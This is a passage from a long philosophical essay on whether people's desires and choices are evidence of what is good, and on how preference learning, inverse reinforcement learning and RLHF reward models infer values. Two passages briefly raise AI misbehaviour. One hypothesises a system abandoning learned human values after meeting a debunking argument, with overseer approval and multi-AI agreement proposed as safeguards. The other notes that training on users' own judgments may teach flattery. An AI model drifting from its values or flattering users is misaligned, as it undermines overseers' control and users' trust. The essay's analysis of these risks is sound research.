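The condition requires the signal to be right on average for each kind of event. A signal that is too high for videos and too low for sleep fails, even if the errors cancel out over a week. Mara's app breaks the condition because the average signal from the videos is 0.7 and their value is 0.2. De Font-Reaulx's own example of failure is a creature for which basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar.

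This explains how a signal could be evidence of value without being what we value. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity regulates motivation. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We could explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of how holy things are, even if nothing is holy, so de Font-Reaulx denies that his view commits him to value realism. But then Kurt's desires could come from a flawless learning process and still be evidence only about Kurt. To conclude that what he wants is good for him, an observer also needs a reason to think that what his mind is estimating is related to his good. We have such a reason in Lonnie's case, because people who recover from dehydration tend to feel better.

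### Too late, too rare or never

Railton acknowledges that the mechanism has limits. He writes that our wants "may at any time differ arbitrarily much from our interests", and that people often live normal lives without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

Delay is one reason. A slightly more elaborate rule, temporal-difference learning, can cope with some of it. The error that drives learning becomes

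$$\delta = [\,r + V(s')\,] - V(s)$$

where *r* is the reward now, *V(s)* is the estimate for the present situation and *V(s′)* is the estimate for the one that follows. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, which is worth 1. The mouse expected nothing, so the error is 1 and the sound acquires a value of 1. If a light now regularly comes on before the sound, the light is followed by something with a value of 1, so it acquires value too. In this way estimates can work backwards from a late result, one step at a time.

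But the chain needs steps that the learner can notice. A drinker feels terrible from a hangover within hours, but may feel nothing from liver damage for years. Railton says that the more indirect the connection between an interest and a bad experience, the less likely the mechanism is to be reliable. He also discusses refined sugar, which tastes sweet immediately but takes decades to cause harm, and which people kept eating in growing amounts even in societies that knew it was bad for them.

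Sometimes there is no feedback. Railton describes societies that neglect the interests of some group, whose members have been brought up not to want what they lack. They may feel no frustration, since they are getting what they want. An observer who took their lack of complaints as evidence that they were doing well would be badly mistaken.

Railton's undergraduate, who thinks he was cut out to be a mathematician, can take courses in mathematics and philosophy and find that he prefers philosophy. People face other choices only once. They can't try out having children, or spend a whole career in one profession and then go back to start another. They can learn from others who have done these things, and Railton thinks that culture makes up for some of the limits of a single life. But he adds that culture also has vast potential to instil wants that go against people's interests. Advertisers,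 for example, try to make us want a watch by photographing it next to attractive, confident people.

The mechanism also corrects overly strong desires more reliably than overly weak ones. Suppose mineral water would usually be worth 0.6 to Lonnie, who starts out expecting 0.5, but his first bottle is from a bad batch and is worth 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, his estimate drops to 0.25. If he expects 0.3 from flat cola, he will choose cola from then on and never discover his mistake. If he had instead overestimated mineral water, he would have kept buying it until disappointment lowered his estimate. So a desire that someone has acted on for years deserves more trust than a long-standing lack of interest in something they have hardly tried.

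### Wanting without liking

In all these cases a person is motivated by what she expects to find satisfying, even if she is mistaken. Experiments on rats suggest that motivation can also be entirely independent of satisfaction.

By the 1980s, neuroscientists knew that certain brain pathways that use the chemical dopamine were central to reward, and most thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed this too, until Berridge's experiments on the pleasure of taste changed their minds.

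To measure a rat's pleasure, Berridge put a taste directly into its mouth and watched its face. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at pleasant tastes. This is a better measure than how much the rat eats, which also depends on how motivated it is to get the food, because the rat doesn't have to approach the food or even swallow. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015) reports that when researchers destroyed the dopamine pathways or blocked dopamine receptors, the animals' motivation to eat changed, but their facial reactions suggested that their pleasure might not have.

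Berridge calls the pleasure of a reward "liking" and the pull towards it "wanting", with quotation marks because his terms don't quite match the everyday words. He and Morten Kringelbach report that each can change without the other. Stimulating one small area of a rat's brain makes the rat enjoy its food more but not eat more of it. Stimulating another makes the rat eat more and work harder for food, with no sign of extra enjoyment.

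Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made cells in part of rats' brains sensitive to light. They then switched on a laser whenever a rat encountered sugar, cocaine or a rod that gave electric shocks, depending on its group. Rats that got the laser with sugar came to pursue only sugar, and rats that got it with cocaine pursued only cocaine. Rats that got it with the rod kept going back and shocking themselves. *Wanting what hurts* (2025) adds that such rats repeatedly climbed over a protective barrier to get to the rod. They also sought out sounds and smells that went with the shocks.

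*Wanting what hurts* suggests that these rats may have been drawn to the rod as an object, rather than to the pain, while finding the shocks as unpleasant as ever. The laser also had effects other than increasing desire. In a different set-up, where rats were learning to fear something, Warlow and colleagues found that it increased their defensive reactions. Anyone who judged only by the first group's climbing would conclude that the rod was good for them.

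Addiction is the nearest human case. Some people go on craving a drug intensely after they have stopped enjoying it. Railton accepts Berridge's distinction, and on his account an addictive drug acts directly on "wanting" and bypasses the correction that "liking" would normally provide. The fault in Mara's app was different, because her estimate was wrong as a result of a wrong signal. An addict may correctly expect no pleasure from the next dose and still crave it, so he would learn nothing from further disappointment. We could find out what he expects by asking him, but not by watching him take the drug.

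Not everyone accepts that "wanting" and "liking" are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) calls the dissociation "apparent" and defends the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory that whatever specifies a reward in the brain explains both why an animal works to get it and what emotion the animal feels on receiving it. Evolution then has to specify the reward only once. Berridge agrees that "wanting" and "liking" normally go together. If they do, experience could still adjust most desires in the way Railton describes. But when the two diverge, "wanting" may more often exceed "liking". *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) reports that the brain's circuits for pleasure are small and fragile while those for "wanting" are robust, and suggests that this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. If so, an observer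 should be especially careful about treating the strength of a craving as a measure of how much good its object will do.

### Did Lonnie only ever want to feel better?

One might object that Lonnie's desires never improved, because he wanted to feel better all along and only learned which drinks would help. The blog post *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009) raises this worry about an earlier paper of Railton's, using the example of someone who wants to try an exotic fruit because she expects a novel and pleasant taste. She seems to want the fruit only for its taste. If she wanted something purely for its own sake, she would have no further expectation that experience could disappoint, so Railton's account wouldn't apply.

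Railton's answer draws on David Hume, who observed that we can be fully convinced that a distant good is greater than a near one and still choose the near one. So correcting someone's beliefs doesn't automatically correct her desires, and her desires also have to change through learning. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a desire for something merely as a means can also lag behind a person's beliefs.

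The blog post also suggests that a person might want something for its own sake even though her desire causally depends on how things turn out. Someone who gets a painful brain-freeze every time he eats ice cream may come to dislike ice cream itself, and keep disliking it after he has learned how to avoid the pain. His aversion isn't instrumental, because it is no longer about avoiding brain-freeze. The example also suggests that this kind of learning can mislead, since there was nothing wrong with the ice cream. De Font-Reaulx rejects the division between means and ends. On his view, nothing has purely instrumental or purely terminal value, because every motivational state aims to track expected basic value.

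Much of this dispute doesn't matter to an observer. Even if Lonnie wants soda water only as a means, his wanting it is good evidence that it will make him feel better. The objection has more force when people want things they will never experience. A woman may want her grandchildren to flourish long after she is dead. Railton allows that people can learn about abstract or impersonal desires if they can detect, at least indirectly, a difference between what they imagined and what they brought about. She won't be alive to detect any difference, so although her desire may be an excellent one, feedback from its results can't be what makes it so.

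### What natural selection tuned the feelings for

Experience corrects desires through how things feel, so feelings need to be a good guide to what is valuable. Natural selection did much to shape them, and it favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants, whether or not it is good.

Philosophers call arguments of this kind evolutionary debunking arguments. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains the idea with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The pill is an undercutting defeater, like the red lamp. In 2006 Sharon Street argued that natural selection is like the pill. It has greatly shaped our values, and we have no reason to think that knowing the truth about value helped anyone to reproduce. It would therefore be a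 remarkable coincidence if our values matched that truth.

Street's argument is meant to undermine all our values. Other arguments are meant to undermine only egoism, for example, or the urge to punish, or the low standing people give to other animals.

Railton has a good reply about a person's own good. Thirst, injury and isolation made our ancestors less likely to survive, and they are also bad for the person who suffers them, so it is no coincidence that they feel bad. What is good for Lonnie also depends on what sort of creature he is, and evolution shaped that along with his feelings. The reply assumes that illness and misery are bad for people. David Enoch defends a more general version, on which survival is at least somewhat good and selection pushed our values towards it. A determined sceptic will say that the goodness of survival is just the kind of thing in question. But a sceptic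 who won't grant even that dehydration is bad for Lonnie is doubting more than the reliability of desires.

The reply also does not rule out a systematic error. Perhaps ancestors who stayed content after each success had fewer children than those who soon became restless. If so, most of us would feel less satisfied with what we have than our circumstances warrant, and experience would not correct the error. Railton himself warns that humans evolved mostly in conditions unlike today's, so what we are driven to pursue may not be what would please us most.

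Some philosophers reply more generally that debunking arguments prove too much, because similar reasoning would undermine many other beliefs. Dale and Saad suggest that when an argument would undermine much of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument. Street responds that our attitudes determine what is valuable. Nobody worries that evolution has misled us about etiquette, because etiquette depends only on our attitudes, and on this view the same is true of value. But Dale and Saad point out that this doesn't protect every value. Suppose that what is wrong depends on what people would believe after fully informed reflection. If they would stop believing that wasting food is always wrong once they learned where that belief came from, then evidence about its origin counts against it.

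Dale and Saad apply these debunking arguments to AI because many AI alignment proposals take human preferences as the target. Even unsound arguments can reduce how confident we should be in some of our values. A system could learn human values perfectly by inverse reinforcement learning and then abandon them when it comes across a debunking argument. Training on human feedback wouldn't prevent this if the raters were ordinary adults with no practice in assessing such arguments. Dale and Saad think a system should err on the side of changing its values too little, because the wrong change could make almost any powerful system dangerous, whereas the right one wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. They recommend training systems to ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action, and propose a "parliament" of AIs with different outlooks that can act only when most or all members agree.

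If selection has biased a desire that all humans share, collecting preferences from a million more people won't reveal the bias, because they all have it too.

### Whose good the feedback reaches

Suppose Lonnie, now recovered, buys a cheap shirt made in a factory that mistreats its workers, whom he will never meet. He expects the shirt to be worth 0.8 to him, and it is, so he has no error to learn from. His desire for the shirt is perfectly accurate as evidence about his own good, but it doesn't reflect the harm to the workers.

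Feedback of this kind corrects a desire only through what happens to the person who has it, so harm to other people can correct his desire only if it affects him too. Sympathy is one way it can, and Railton, following Hume, gives sympathy a large role in how people learn to care about things beyond the present moment. Lonnie might enjoy the shirt less if he saw the seamstress at work, but he doesn't see her.

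Railton describes another route, through society. Roughly, he considers an action morally right when it would be rational to approve of it with full information and everyone's interests counted equally. A society that disregards a group's interests creates a potential for discontent. If discontent emerges, it pressures the society to take those interests more seriously. His examples include rebellions against feudal estates and the movements for voting rights and collective bargaining.

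This is much weaker than the process that changed Lonnie's taste for milk. Milk made him ill within hours, whereas serfdom lasted for centuries. Railton notes that obstacles such as repression, or a group's being too scattered to organise, can keep discontent from having any effect, and that other social forces push the opposite way. Farm animals can't organise at all, and the pressure a group can exert also depends on its power, which has little to do with how badly others are wronging it.

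To judge how strongly a desire counts as evidence of value, an observer can therefore ask what would have happened to the person if the desire had been mistaken. If she wanted food, rest or the company of a particular friend, she would probably have discovered the mistake, and more than once. But she could enjoy acting on a desire that harms only strangers all her life without discovering that it was mistaken.

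## What a preference learner infers from choices

A preference learner has only a record of what people chose, unlike the companion who saw Lonnie's cravings shift from milk to soda water. The learner must first infer people's preferences from their choices, and most methods do this with the same short formula.

### The choice formula

When a person can have either A or B, the standard choice model gives the probability that she picks A as

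$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(u(A) - u(B)))}$$

Here *u(A)* and *u(B)* are scores for how strongly she prefers each option, exp is the exponential function, and β (beta) measures how consistently she picks the option with the higher score. If the scores are equal, she picks A half the time, whatever β is. If A's score is higher by 1, she picks A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows, her chance of picking the higher-scored option approaches 100%. AI researchers call this pattern Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics.

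On each of 100 evenings, Mara can read her novel or watch short videos, and she picks the videos on 70 of them. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\beta\,(u(\text{videos}) - u(\text{novel})) = \ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$$

The gap between the scores is 0.85 if β is 1 and 0.42 if β is 2. Mara might care a fair amount about how she spends the evening but choose carelessly, or care half as much and choose twice as consistently. Both would produce the same record of choices, so the learner can only find the product of β and the gap. The scores also have no natural zero, since adding 5 to both leaves the gap unchanged.

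This matters for judging how strong Mara's preference is, though not for predicting her next hundred evenings. If her sister also picks videos on 70 evenings in 100 and they have to share one phone, their records don't show which of them would mind going without it more.

The record doesn't even show that β is positive. If it were negative, Mara would pick videos more often the less she liked them. Engineers assume that β is positive, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations wouldn't rule out a negative β.

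With three or more options, the probability of choosing each is proportional to exp(β × its score), so adding an option never changes the odds between the others. Erna, the polite dinner guest, breaks this rule by taking an apple only when there is also an orange.

### Slips and steady pulls

The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones. Suppose that on one evening in five Mara is distracted and grabs whatever is nearest, which is the phone half the time and the book the other half. On the other evenings she picks videos 75% of the time. She still watches videos on 70 evenings in 100, so the learner infers a product of 0.85, although her attentive choices alone would have given 1.10. Because her distraction favours neither option, it makes the gap between them look smaller than it is but can't reverse it.

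Chance also makes any hundred evenings a little unrepresentative, but a longer record reduces this problem. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the product is 0.42 to 1.28 with 100 evenings, and would be 0.80 to 0.89 with 10,000 evenings and the same proportion of videos.

Now suppose instead that the app starts playing a video whenever Mara unlocks her phone, and that this affects her choices as much as adding 1.25 to the score for videos would. With β = 1, she would favour the novel by 0.40 without this pull and pick videos on about 40 evenings in 100. With it, she picks them on 70, and the learner attributes the whole 0.85 difference in scores to her preferences. After 10,000 evenings, it would assign a probability close to 1 to the false conclusion that she prefers videos.

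Mara's desires may be perfectly sound here. The error is in what the learner makes of her behaviour.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, although engineers had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s under the name inverse optimal control. Early algorithms looked for a single reward function that would explain what a person did. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued that behaviour usually contains too little information to identify just one. In one of their examples, someone keeps taking an action that leads by chance to one of three places, and a reward at any of the three would explain the choice.

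They therefore proposed treating each action as evidence. The learner begins with a probability for every reward function it considers possible, then updates those probabilities as it watches. To do this, it needs to know how likely each action would be under each reward function, and this is where the choice formula comes in:

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation}, R) \propto \exp(\beta\,Q^*(\text{situation}, \text{action}, R))$$

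*Q\** is the total reward the person can expect if she takes the action now and makes the best choice at every later step. It replaces the simple score because people often do things for what comes later. For example, someone who walks to a bus stop in the rain is probably doing it to catch the bus, not because she enjoys getting wet.

A learner that knows nothing about Mara might consider three possibilities equally likely: videos are ahead by 1, the two options are level, or the novel is ahead by 1. With β = 1, she would pick videos 73%, 50% or 27% of the time respectively. If she picks videos three evenings in a row, the learner's probabilities for the three possibilities become 73%, 23% and 4%.

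The value of β determines how strongly each evening's choice counts as evidence. If she picks videos once, that favours "videos ahead by 1" over "novel ahead by 1" by a ratio of exp(β), which is about 2.7 if β is 1 and about 20 if β is 3. If β is 0, the ratio is 1, so her choice isn't evidence either way. An engineer who sets β is deciding in advance how reliably people's choices reflect their preferences. Setting β too high will make the learner draw confident conclusions from a few careless swipes.

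Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person isn't experimenting and that her way of choosing doesn't change over time, so their method suits people who have already corrected their desires through experience. Lonnie's early trips break both assumptions, since he is still finding out which drinks help. A learner that applied the method to all twelve trips would give his early cravings for milk the same weight as his later, better-informed ones for soda water.

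Researchers still use the same formula. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) calls it standard and applies it to simulated motorway driving, a lunar landing game and two Atari games. Theirs is the first Bayesian method shown to learn from raw pixels. Methods that produce a single best guess are already used at a far larger scale, for example in Google Maps navigation. But Bajgar and colleagues point out that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations, and that a single guess doesn't show this.

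A learner that tracks its uncertainty can also try to reduce it. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner chooses the starting points for an expert's demonstrations to learn as much as possible from them. If it is uncertain whether the expert minds mud more than water, it can choose a starting point near both.

### A machine that stays uncertain

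A robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning could infer that she wants coffee, but a robot that wanted coffee for itself would not be useful. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to introduce what researchers now usually call assistance games, which underlie Russell's proposal. In these games, the robot is uncertain what the human wants. Both players receive the human's reward, so the robot gains from making coffee only if she wants some.

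Because the human does better if the robot understands her, she has a reason to choose actions that are informative as well as useful. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, the human and the robot make office supplies. The human first makes any two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose a person values a paperclip at 0.55 and a staple at 0.45. If she thinks only about her own turn, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.10. A robot that expects people to act this way, and that began with no idea of her tastes, learns only that she prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, worth 49.5. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.10 on her own turn but gains 0.50 on the robot's.

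A robot that didn't realise she was teaching would draw a slightly different conclusion from her making one of each. It would infer that she had no preference at all, since someone with even a slight preference would have made two of the same thing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that how the robot should update depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. This follows from the law of likelihood.

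The 2016 game assumed a rational human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to relax that assumption and solve larger games, but the games remained small for years, with fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. The assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. If it builds the walls too high and the player breaks one of the extra blocks, it removes the others. Participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

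Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a model of how people build, which let them test the choice formula against real behaviour. One of their models pursued the finished house with some randomness, roughly as the formula assumes. It completed 79% of a house in three minutes, whereas people completed 25%. Its prediction error was about 12, compared with about 2 for a model that imitated recordings of five people. The assistant they tested with participants had trained with a model that combined imitation and planning.

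So the formula poorly described how these people built houses. The test was demanding because a player has many possible moves at each step and the formula has to predict every one. The formula may do better when someone compares just two answers.

Using assistance games to train chatbots is still only a proposal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating each message as a move in the game, which would give the assistant a reason to ask what the user means before it answers.

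### Reward models for language models

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as "arguably the most common approach" to alignment for now. This approach uses a version of the choice formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. They gave each item a strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison was its strength divided by the sum of the two items' strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score, this is the formula above with β set to 1.

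Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most preference training of language models relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Engineers typically build the reward model by altering a language model, and for every comparison they calculate a loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen answer over rejected answer})$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. The engineers adjust the model to minimize the average loss. When 70 of 100 raters pick answer A over answer B, the average loss is smallest if A scores 0.85 more than B, the same figure as for Mara's evenings.

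Mara's 70 out of 100 reflected one person's wavering, but the same split among raters could mean that 70 are certain A is better and 30 are equally certain B is. The formula still fits a gap of 0.85, so the reward model treats a firm disagreement as a mild preference that everyone shares.

Training also discards information that raters provide. In some early projects, raters used an eight-point scale to record which of two answers they preferred and how strongly, but the engineers trained the reward model only on which answer each rater preferred.

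A comparison also doesn't show that either answer is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may be wrong, as long as it is better than the alternative. Raters compare answers to the same question, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one question would leave the model's predictions unchanged. A poem that scores 3 may therefore be a worse answer to its question than a proof that scores 2 is to its own. At most, these preferences are evidence that one answer is better than another to the same question.

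### Desires and ratings

So far, "preference" has referred to both Mara's choice of videos and a paid rater's choice between two answers. Oddie's and Railton's accounts of desire apply very differently to these two choices.

Clicks and purchases are the behaviors most likely to express desires. When Mara taps on a video, she is probably drawn to it, unless she is tapping out of habit. A purchase is often better evidence than a click because the buyer gives up money she could have spent on something else. Other behaviors are harder to interpret. Lambert mentions the time someone spends on a page, closing a tab, and asking a chatbot the same question again. A repeated question suggests the user didn't like the first answer, but she might close a tab because she found what she wanted or because she gave up.

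Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that paid raters' comparisons are typically judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind", not expressions of the raters' own preferences as users. A rater judges how good something is as an answer of the kind the instructions describe. They cite a 2017 project by Christiano and colleagues in which people judged how well a robot achieved its goal, and a 2022 project by Ouyang and colleagues in which people judged how well answers followed instructions. A rater who finds limericks tedious can still tell which of two limericks is better. A threatening letter can also be excellent of its kind even though it would be better if nobody had written it.

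Oddie's argument doesn't apply directly to a rater's choice between two limericks, because it starts from how things seem to someone who wants them, and the rater needn't want either one. She provides a judgment, which other people can rely on as they rely on a referee's decision. Its worth as evidence depends on whether she is competent and careful, and on whether she was asked the right question.

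Railton's account fits even worse. Lonnie stopped wanting milk because it made him ill. A rater who compares two answers about dehydration doesn't have to drink anything, so picking the worse answer won't make her ill. Any correction would come from whoever checks her work, and it would teach her what the checker approves of.

Desires can still influence a rater's choice indirectly. Developers presumably ask for helpful answers because users want help, and a rater may imagine being the user and notice which answer appeals to her. But the developer could misjudge what users want or describe it badly in the instructions, and the rater could misread them. Each possible error weakens the connection between the users' desires and her choice.

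Some comparisons come from users rather than paid raters. Some chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which she prefers. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures, and Lambert reports that companies train on the ones users select. These users want something for themselves, so their choices are much closer to Mara's. But Lambert says it is an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, because this might teach the system to tell people what they want to hear. A paid rater has less reason to enjoy the flattery, but also has less of a desire for the learner to infer.

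The wording of the question matters too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories. Those answers are good evidence of what the users would enjoy, but weak evidence that the model would be good overall, because it also affects authors' interests. Even when raters are asked whether an image is harmful, their majority verdict will be a poor guide if most of them don't notice that it is demeaning.

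### What raters believe about the system

A rater's choice can also depend on what she thinks the system will do with it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a rater who compares two clips of a self-driving car. In one it takes a quick route along the edge of a cliff, and in the other it takes a slow route well away from the edge. The car arrives safely in both. A rater who trusts the car will prefer the quick route, while one who thinks it might swerve will prefer the slow one, even if the two raters value time and safety in the same way.

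A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a quick trip is worth 2 if it goes well and −8 if the car crashes, and a slow trip is always worth 1. A rater who thinks the chance of a crash is 5% values the quick trip at 1.5. With β = 1, she picks it 62% of the time. A rater who thinks the chance is 20% values it at 0 and picks it 27% of the time. A learner that ignored their beliefs would conclude that the first rater likes fast driving and the second doesn't.

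To test whether beliefs affect ratings, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a video of a simulated car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. A control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove legally along the same path for the same length of time, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. The researchers told participants that their preferences would help improve the car.

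Each group had 46 people after attention checks and random removals to make the groups equal in size. The researchers averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence. The three groups differed overall (p = 0.033), and people who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The control group didn't differ significantly from either.

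The effect was small. If you drew one person at random from each of the two video groups, the chance that the one who had seen the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other was. The study is reasonable evidence that a short video can change people's ratings, but a poor guide to how much beliefs affect ratings in ordinary practice, because the researchers excluded nearly half the participants and all the less confident answers. Watching a crash may also simply make people more cautious about driving in general. When asked straight after the video which skills the car should learn, people who had seen the crash wrote more negative comments about its safety. This suggests that the video changed their beliefs about the car, but it doesn't rule out a more general effect on their mood.

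In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues studied how raters' mistaken beliefs about a program could affect its training. Artificial raters compared routes across a small grid with a goal and two cliffs, and the program learned from their choices. When the program always moved as intended, it scored 7.9 on average if the raters knew this, but 3.5 if they thought half its moves were random. When half its moves really were random, raters who thought it always moved as intended taught it to walk too near the cliffs, and it scored −8.5, compared with −7.4 for raters who knew the truth. But when a tenth of its moves were random, raters who wrongly thought it always moved as intended produced a higher score (3.1) than raters with accurate beliefs (1.5).

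## Whether the evidential view justifies learning from preferences

Suppose a learner had a perfect choice model and could work out exactly what everyone prefers. It would still not know whether people prefer good things. On the evidential view, preferences matter to a learner because they indicate what is good, and Oddie's and Railton's accounts of desire seem to be just what this view needs. Combined with preference learning, they suggest an argument:

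1. What people choose is evidence of what they desire.
2. What people desire is evidence of what is good.
3. So a learner that fits a model to people's choices is learning about what is good.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because evidence doesn't always pass along a chain.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose Henrik might buy any of 200 things this year, 100 of which would be good for him. He strongly wants 60 of the good ones and 30 of the others. His strong desires are therefore evidence of value, since strongly wanting a thing raises the probability that it is good for him from 50% to 67%.

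Of the 200 things, he buys 24 at the tobacconist's, and he strongly wants 22 of those. A purchase there is therefore excellent evidence of a strong desire, raising the probability of one from 45% to 92%. But only two of the 24, a newspaper and a birthday card, are good for him, so learning that he bought something there should lower our probability that it is good for him from 50% to 8%.

A learner that simply joined the two steps together would calculate

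$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{bought}) = P(\text{good} \mid \text{wanted})\,P(\text{wanted} \mid \text{bought}) + P(\text{good} \mid \text{not wanted})\,P(\text{not wanted} \mid \text{bought})$$

which comes to 0.67 × 0.92 + 0.36 × 0.08, or about 64%. The calculation is correct only if, once we know whether Henrik wants a thing, learning where he bought it makes no further difference to how likely it is to be good. Statisticians then say that the desire screens off the purchase from the value. The earlier figures for Mara's videos met this condition because the example stipulated it. Henrik's purchases don't, because tobacconists mostly sell tobacco.

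Real choice data probably break the condition often. Companies record the choices that are easy to record, such as taps and purchases, and people make many of these choices where somebody profits from making them want things. Most of the desires behind a shopping log may therefore not be for good things, even if most human desires are.

The conclusion also treats fitting a person's choices as if it were learning about value. A model fitted to Henrik's receipts would give cigarettes a high score, which would be accurate as a forecast of what he will buy next. But an engineer would be wrong to treat that score as an estimate of what is good for Henrik and train another system to raise it.

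### How economists defended a similar inference

Economists have faced a version of this problem for much longer. When a city considers building a bridge, they often add up what supporters would pay for it, subtract what opponents would need in compensation, and recommend the option with the highest total. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) explains that this method, called cost-benefit analysis, uses willingness to pay to measure people's preferences, and the satisfaction of those preferences to measure their welfare, or how well their lives go for them.

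Many economists justify the second step with the constitutive view, on which a person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers. Hausman and McPherson reject this view because people prefer some things for other people's sake, and because false beliefs can lead even a selfish person to prefer what is worse for her. But they think welfare economics can do without this or any other philosophical theory of welfare, because it needs preferences only as evidence of what is good for people. Preferences are reliable evidence when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what serves them.

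In later work Hausman lists three conditions: the person has true beliefs about her options, she is competent to judge what is good for her, and she aims at her own good in choosing. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, uses a drink that contains arsenic to show how each can fail. One person drinks it because she doesn't know what arsenic is. Another is in such a bad emotional state that she wrongly thinks dying would be good for her. A third knows that it will kill her and that dying is bad for her, but drinks it because nothing else will convince the authorities that the water supply for millions of people is poisoned. None of these choices is evidence that the drink is good for the person who made it.

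People who meet the conditions can still make mistakes, so Hausman and McPherson also need a reason to trust preferences over the alternatives. *The Evidential Solution?* (Pach 2020), a student thesis on the debate, attributes two reasons to them. First, a resident usually knows more about her own circumstances than the government does, and cares more about her own welfare. Second, when residents misjudge what is good for them, their mistakes are likely to be less systematic than a legislator's.

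Both arguments compare a resident with an official, and they may not apply to AI. A chatbot can know far more than its user about how two medicines interact, though less about what her week is like. The argument about mistakes works only if people's errors go in different directions, and an app that automatically starts the next video pushes millions of people in the same direction.

Hausman and McPherson leave it to economists to check case by case whether the conditions hold. Pach gives climate policy as a case where the conditions fail. Few people know enough about the climate to judge how a policy would affect them, and many want climate change to stop for reasons other than their own welfare.

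### Reliable, or only the best available?

The philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that this defence is unfinished. According to Pach, he starts with the word "self-interested", which could mean several things:

- *The preference is about oneself.* Most preferences are mixed. A resident may want the bridge partly because it would shorten her commute and partly because it would help her elderly father. A preference purely about oneself can also be for something harmful.
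- *The preference is for what is really good for oneself.* Preferences like this are reliable by definition, but an economist would have to know what is good for people in order to pick them out.
- *The preference follows one's own judgment of what is good for oneself.* This is closest to what Hausman and McPherson seem to mean, but it makes preferences only as reliable as the judgments behind them, and Sarch thinks those judgments tend to fail in the same cases as the preferences did.

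Sarch therefore wants an argument that self-interested preferences are reliable, or at least that they are the best evidence of welfare we have. These are very different standards. If the only thermometer in the house is right on 55 days in 100, it is the best one available, but it is still no basis for choosing a feverish child's dose of medicine. Similarly, a developer who shows only that preferences are better evidence than the alternatives has not shown that they are reliable enough to train a powerful system on.

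The demand seems very hard to meet for preferences in general, but more manageable for one type of choice at a time. Railton's account suggests looking at people who have often tried a thing and quickly felt the results, since they should choose better than people who haven't. Researchers can also compare choices with outcomes that nearly everyone agrees are good, such as recovering from an illness.

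### Can the evidence be neutral about welfare?

That comparison relies on a view about what is good, and Hausman wanted to avoid relying on a theory of welfare. He uses platitudes instead, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Most people accept these whatever theory they hold. But if we already know from a platitude that illness is bad, we don't need to learn it from anyone's choices. Hersch suggests a more charitable reading, on which economists use platitudes to identify the kinds of situations in which people choose well. They can then trust choices in similar situations that no platitude covers, such as choosing between cotton and polyester school uniforms.

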